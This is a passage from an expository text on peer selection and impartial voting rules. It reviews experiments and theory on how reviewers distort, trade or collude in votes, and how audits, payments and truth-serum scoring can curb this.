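Every rule described so far removes one motive for misreporting, the voter's own wish to win, but chooses a worse winner for some sets of votes. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much candidates act on that motive and which other motives remain.

### Do candidates distort their votes?

A single ballot like Messi's can't settle the matter, but an experiment can vary the stakes and compare the votes.

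In *Peer review and competition in the art exhibition game* (2016), Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing had 144 participants make artworks and review one another's. In one version the winners split a prize, so each additional winner reduced the others' shares. In another, any number could win and every winner received the same prize. Olckers and Walsh report that participants who had to share gave direct competitors lower scores than other peers, while those who didn't have to share scored both groups about the same. In the second version, as under an impartial rule, reviewers gained nothing by marking down a rival, so the comparison is some evidence that people stop distorting their reviews when they no longer benefit from it.

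Competition made the art more varied, but reviewers agreed with one another less. Times Higher Education reported that more works were rejected without any gain in the quality of those accepted. Balietti thought the most likely reason was that participants had marked down good work.

*Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information* (Hussam, Rigol and Roth, 2020) reports a field experiment with 1,345 owners of very small businesses in the Indian city of Amravati. Groups of about five neighbours ranked themselves and one another on profits, on how much they would earn from extra capital, and on other measures. The researchers told a random half that the rankings were only for research, and the other half that the rankings would help decide who received grants of $100. The correlation between the rankings and the true outcomes was 24% to 35% lower in the half told about the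 grants. Owners favoured themselves, their families and their close friends. The nomination models forbid votes for oneself, so some of this distortion may not arise in them.

The neighbours had a good deal of useful information. In the published version of the paper, Hussam, Rigol and Roth (2022) estimate that the grants earned an average of 9.4% a month, and between 24% and 30% a month for owners whose peers ranked them in the top third. Masetto and Ubfal, in *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs*, reproduced the main findings and found one minor coding error.

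People are not automatically good at manipulation. Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2020), in *Catch Me if I Can*, studied 55 students playing a 20-player game. Each player had a secret value from 1 to 20, learned the values of four others and ranked them. The game then combined everyone's rankings into a final order. The researchers told the students to manipulate, so the experiment measures their skill at manipulation, not their willingness to do it.

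In the first round, half the students whose strategy the researchers could classify reversed the true order, which on average gains nothing. A better strategy is to put the closest rivals last. A player worth 10 who must rank players worth 16, 12, 7 and 2 would list them as 2, 16, 7, 12. Against truthful bots, the share of students using this strategy rose from 37% in the first round to 96% in the fourth, helped by feedback and a hint. When the students played one another in the fifth round, 78% kept using it and 16% used a strategy designed to beat it. Few voters for an annual prize get this much practice, but they hardly need it with simple nominations, where the obvious move is to leave out the front-runner.

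### No reward for an honest or careful ballot

Olckers and Walsh warn that bad outcomes can persist under an impartial rule because it gives voters no selfish reason to be honest. The rule might select somebody whom nobody honestly supports, and no voter would have a selfish reason to change their ballot, even if the change would produce a better winner.

The usual argument is that agents who cannot affect their own chances of being selected will vote according to their disinterested opinion, because they have no other basis for voting. Some models assume that people tell the truth when they gain nothing by lying.

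Even a voter who cares only about merit may not vote for the candidate they think is best. Suppose five agents use majority with default, where agent 5 wins unless another agent gets votes from three of agents 1 to 4. Agents 2 and 4 nominate agent 3. Agent 1 thinks agent 2 is best, agent 3 second and agent 5 worst. If agent 1 votes honestly for agent 2, agent 5 wins, so agent 1 does better by voting for agent 3, who then wins. This is ordinary tactical voting, and it does less harm than sabotage because it serves the voter's view of merit. Random dictatorship avoids it, since a ballot matters only if it is drawn, and then it alone decides the winner.

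Impartiality does not protect against careless reviews. *PeerBTS* (Lyon, Lev and Mattei, 2026) considers reviewers who must spend time reading proposals and who care only about having their own selected. It proves that no strategyproof rule can reward this effort if it gives all agents equal influence and uses only the reviews. Under such a rule, a reviewer has the same chance of selection after a random review as after a careful one, and the careful one takes more time. Stelmakh and colleagues cite research on peer-assessed hiring as evidence that reviewers do put in less effort under impartial rules.

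One remedy is to reward reviewers who agree with the consensus, but a reviewer who finds an error in a proof and expects the others to miss it then does better by keeping quiet. One scheme for allocating telescope time uses this kind of reward, moving applicants up the ranking if their reviews match everyone else's.

Lyon and colleagues instead ask each reviewer for a verdict and a prediction of how many other reviewers will approve. They score the answers with the Robust Bayesian Truth Serum, a method from research on surveys. To score a reviewer's verdict, the method shifts a second reviewer's prediction up if the first reviewer approved and down if not, then checks the result against a third reviewer's verdict. Suppose the second reviewer predicts 80% approval. The method shifts this to 100% if the first reviewer approves and to 60% if not. If the first reviewer dislikes the proposal and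 expects 70% approval, that expectation is closer to 60% than to 100%, so an honest rejection earns the better score on average, even though most others will approve. A separate score rewards the reviewer's own prediction.

Out of k places, Lyon and colleagues reserve some for the reviewers with the best prediction scores and fill the rest on merit by an existing strategyproof rule. If the prediction places skip anyone who has already won on merit, an agent can gain by lying. Suppose there is one place of each kind, and honest reports rank the agents 1, 2, 3, 4 on merit and 2, 3, 1, 4 on prediction. Agents 1 and 2 win. But if agent 3 submits a false review that lifts agent 2 above agent 1 on merit, agent 2 takes the merit place and the prediction place passes to agent 3. To prevent this, the group must draw up the two lists separately and award fewer places when somebody is on both.

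Rewarding good forecasts means the selection is no longer impartial, because an agent's report is supposed to affect that agent's own chances. An agent does best by reporting honestly only if the others are honest too. Some places also go to good forecasters whose own proposals may be poor, and a group with a single prize cannot spare a place for them.

### Trading votes

Impartiality stops agents from helping themselves, but not from helping one another. In the earlier five-agent example, nobody nominates agent 4 or 5, so under random dictatorship neither can win. If they agree to nominate each other, each has a one-in-five chance.

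Alon and colleagues call a rule *group strategyproof* if no coalition can misreport in a way that benefits all its members. When agents may abstain, no such rule for a single prize, even a randomized one, can guarantee more than 1/(n − 1) of the top score. This is little better than drawing a winner at random without looking at the ballots, which guarantees 1/n. In a group of 100, the two figures are 1/99 and 1/100. With k prizes, they are k/(n − 1) and k/n.

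The proof for a single prize extends the two-agent argument behind the ceiling of 1/2:

1. When everybody abstains, at least two agents have a chance of at most 1/(n − 1). Otherwise the chances would add up to more than 1.
2. Let these two nominate each other. They cannot both gain, so one of them, say i, still has a chance of at most 1/(n − 1).
3. Let i withdraw its nomination. As before, its chance doesn't change but it now has the only vote, so the guarantee is at most 1/(n − 1).

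The proof uses only coalitions of two, so forbidding larger conspiracies is not what makes the requirement so demanding.

Impartial deterministic rules for one prize are group strategyproof, meaning that no coalition can change its votes so that every member gains, because two agents can't both go from losing to winning. With single nominations, the Twin Threshold Mechanism therefore has this property and still keeps its loss to order √n. But members of a coalition need not all gain from the same vote, since one may be repaid in money or with a vote next year. If a coalition also succeeds when one member gains and the rest lose nothing, only rules that ignore the ballots are safe. Whenever agent i's vote can raise agent j's chance of winning, i can help j without changing its own chance, because the rule is impartial.

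Olckers and Walsh describe rings in academic peer review in which one researcher praises a second, the second praises a third, and the third praises the first. Dividing the group into subgroups and counting only the reviews between them helps a little. Members of the same subgroup can then no longer benefit from trading favorable reviews, but members of different subgroups still can.

The rule can also make collusion less profitable. Suppose an agency gives aid to anyone whose neighbour confirms that they are poor. A rich claimant can pay the neighbour to agree. In a scheme that Olckers and Walsh attribute to Rai, two neighbours share a fixed budget if both claim to be poor, but if they agree that only one of them is poor, that person gets all of it. If one of them really is poor, the pair gets no extra money by lying.

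### Friends and enemies

Some voters already want a particular person to win and need no bargain to vote for them. The owners in Amravati favoured relatives and close friends as well as themselves. An impartial rule may even encourage this, because voting for a friend cannot hurt the voter's own chance of winning, as it can under plurality.

Caring about who else wins is harmless if agents want deserving candidates to win. Alon and colleagues consider agents who get a utility of 1 from being selected and β from the selection of each agent they honestly support. If β is at least 1, nobody has a reason to lie, even under a rule that selects the agents with the most nominations and breaks ties in a fixed order.

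*Peer Selection with Friends and Enemies* (Bloch, Dutta and Dziubiński, 2025) studies loyalties that have nothing to do with merit. A planner wants to give a cash grant to one member of a group. The members all know which of them are needy, but the planner doesn't. Any two members are friends, enemies or neutral towards each other. Each member cares first about their own chance, and only then about raising their friends' chances and lowering their enemies'. The planner wants a rule that makes honesty a dominant strategy and selects a needy person whenever there is one.

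In many groups, a planner who knows who is neutral towards whom can find a needy person from honest reports. The planner uses a rule that counts each member's reports only about people towards whom that member is neutral. Members can't affect their own chances or those of their friends and enemies, so they have no reason to lie. The rule always finds a needy person if, for every two members, somebody else is neutral towards both.

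Enemies can also be honest judges. One rule picks a member, k, to receive any probability it doesn't give to others, and asks k's enemies to report on their other enemies. A judge who falsely calls an enemy "not needy" only moves the grant to another enemy, possibly k. The rule works if every two of the other members share an enemy who is also an enemy of k. A similar rule uses friends.

If the planner doesn't know the relationships, no rule can do what the planner wants in a group of four or more. Bloch and colleagues' proof for four people compares two situations. In situation A, only person 1 is needy, and persons 1 and 2 are enemies. In situation B, only person 4 is needy, and persons 3 and 4 are enemies. In both, all other pairs are neutral.

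When everyone reports honestly in A, person 1 wins for certain. If person 1 switches to the report they would make in B, they must still win, or someone in B could gain by lying. Person 2 then switches to the report they would make in B. If this lowered person 1's chance of winning, person 2 would have a reason to lie in A, because person 1 is an enemy, so person 1 still wins for certain. Similarly, when everyone reports honestly in B, person 4 wins, and must still win after person 4 and then person 3 switch to their reports from A. Both sequences of switches end with the same four reports, so persons 1 and 4 would both have to win.

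Honesty remains a dominant strategy under two weaker rules, even when the planner knows nothing about the relationships. The first is a version of random dictatorship: the person drawn must choose a friend if they have any, and a needy friend if possible. The second, the *duples* rule, draws two candidates at random and lets everybody else vote between them.

Suppose each person is needy with probability 30%. In a group of six or more where everyone has exactly one friend and no enemies, random dictatorship selects a needy person 30% of the time, the same as choosing at random, because the person drawn has only one friend to choose. The duples rule selects a needy person 51% of the time, which is the probability that at least one of two people is needy. If everyone has three friends, the figure for random dictatorship rises to about 66%, while the duples rule cannot exceed 51%.

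Bloch and colleagues also examine groups in which a friend's friend is a friend and an enemy's enemy is a friend. Even when the planner knows all the relationships, a fully successful rule exists for four or more people only if everyone is friends or the group falls into at least three blocs that are neutral towards one another, so there is no such rule for a group split into two hostile camps.

These results concern a fact that everyone in the group knows, which is an easier case than awarding a prize for merit. An organiser who knows the conflicts of interest can at least put friends in the same subgroup and count only votes for people in other subgroups. Olckers and Walsh call for more work on nepotism that the organiser cannot observe.

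### Audits and payments

Olckers and Walsh compare impartial rules with checking reports and punishing false ones, and with paying for truthful ones. A group can combine all three approaches, although most research has concentrated on impartial rules.

Audits require a truth that somebody can check, such as a household's income or the correct mark for an assignment. Checking everything would make the peer reports pointless, so the aim is to check a few and deter lying in the rest. An instructor can mark a few assignments and distribute them among the student graders without saying which they are. An aid agency can limit its investigations to cases where neighbours contradict each other. If people know one another's circumstances perfectly, the threat of investigation alone may keep everybody honest. But real reports contain errors, so a disagreement does not prove that anyone lied.

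People also choose lies that are hard to check. In the envelope experiment that Olckers and Walsh cite, participants competing for a bonus undercounted their peers' letters, but they relied more on marking down the quality of the work.

A statistical test can look for manipulation without checking any single report. Stelmakh and colleagues developed one that compares the final position of each reviewer's own work with the position it would have had if the reviewer had ranked the others at random. This comparison is used to determine whether reviewers help their own work more than chance would explain. With honest rankings from outsiders for comparison, the test detected manipulation in 57% to 100% of trials in the first four rounds of the students' game. Without those rankings, it never detected manipulation in more than 17% of trials. In the fifth round it detected little with or without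 them, which Stelmakh and colleagues attribute to an unlucky assignment of players. The test can show that a group contains manipulators but can't identify them, so the organiser doesn't know whom to punish.

There is stronger evidence for payments. Hussam and colleagues paid a random selection of the owners in Amravati according to the Robust Bayesian Truth Serum. The payments doubled the predictive power of owners' reports about other members of their group, but did little for their reports about themselves. According to the researchers' own summary, *Allocating capital to microentrepreneurs through community surveys in India* (VoxDev, 2019), owners who were paid almost stopped favouring friends and family, a bias that an impartial rule would not have reduced. Making people report in front of their neighbours had no effect when grants were at stake.

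Olckers and Walsh doubt that payments suit purely subjective reports, because a participant can always say that an odd nomination was an honest opinion. Audits face the same difficulty, since no inspector could establish whether Messi really thought Neymar was the best player of 2021. An impartial rule doesn't need a budget or a truth that can be checked, so it is best suited to prizes that depend on judgement.

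Impartiality makes selection less accurate, and Stelmakh and colleagues point out that organisers cannot judge whether this loss is worthwhile without knowing how much manipulation they would otherwise face. Some manipulation may be tolerable. Olckers and Walsh note that the common alternative of having an outside committee read applications can be more expensive and choose less well than peers who manipulate a little.
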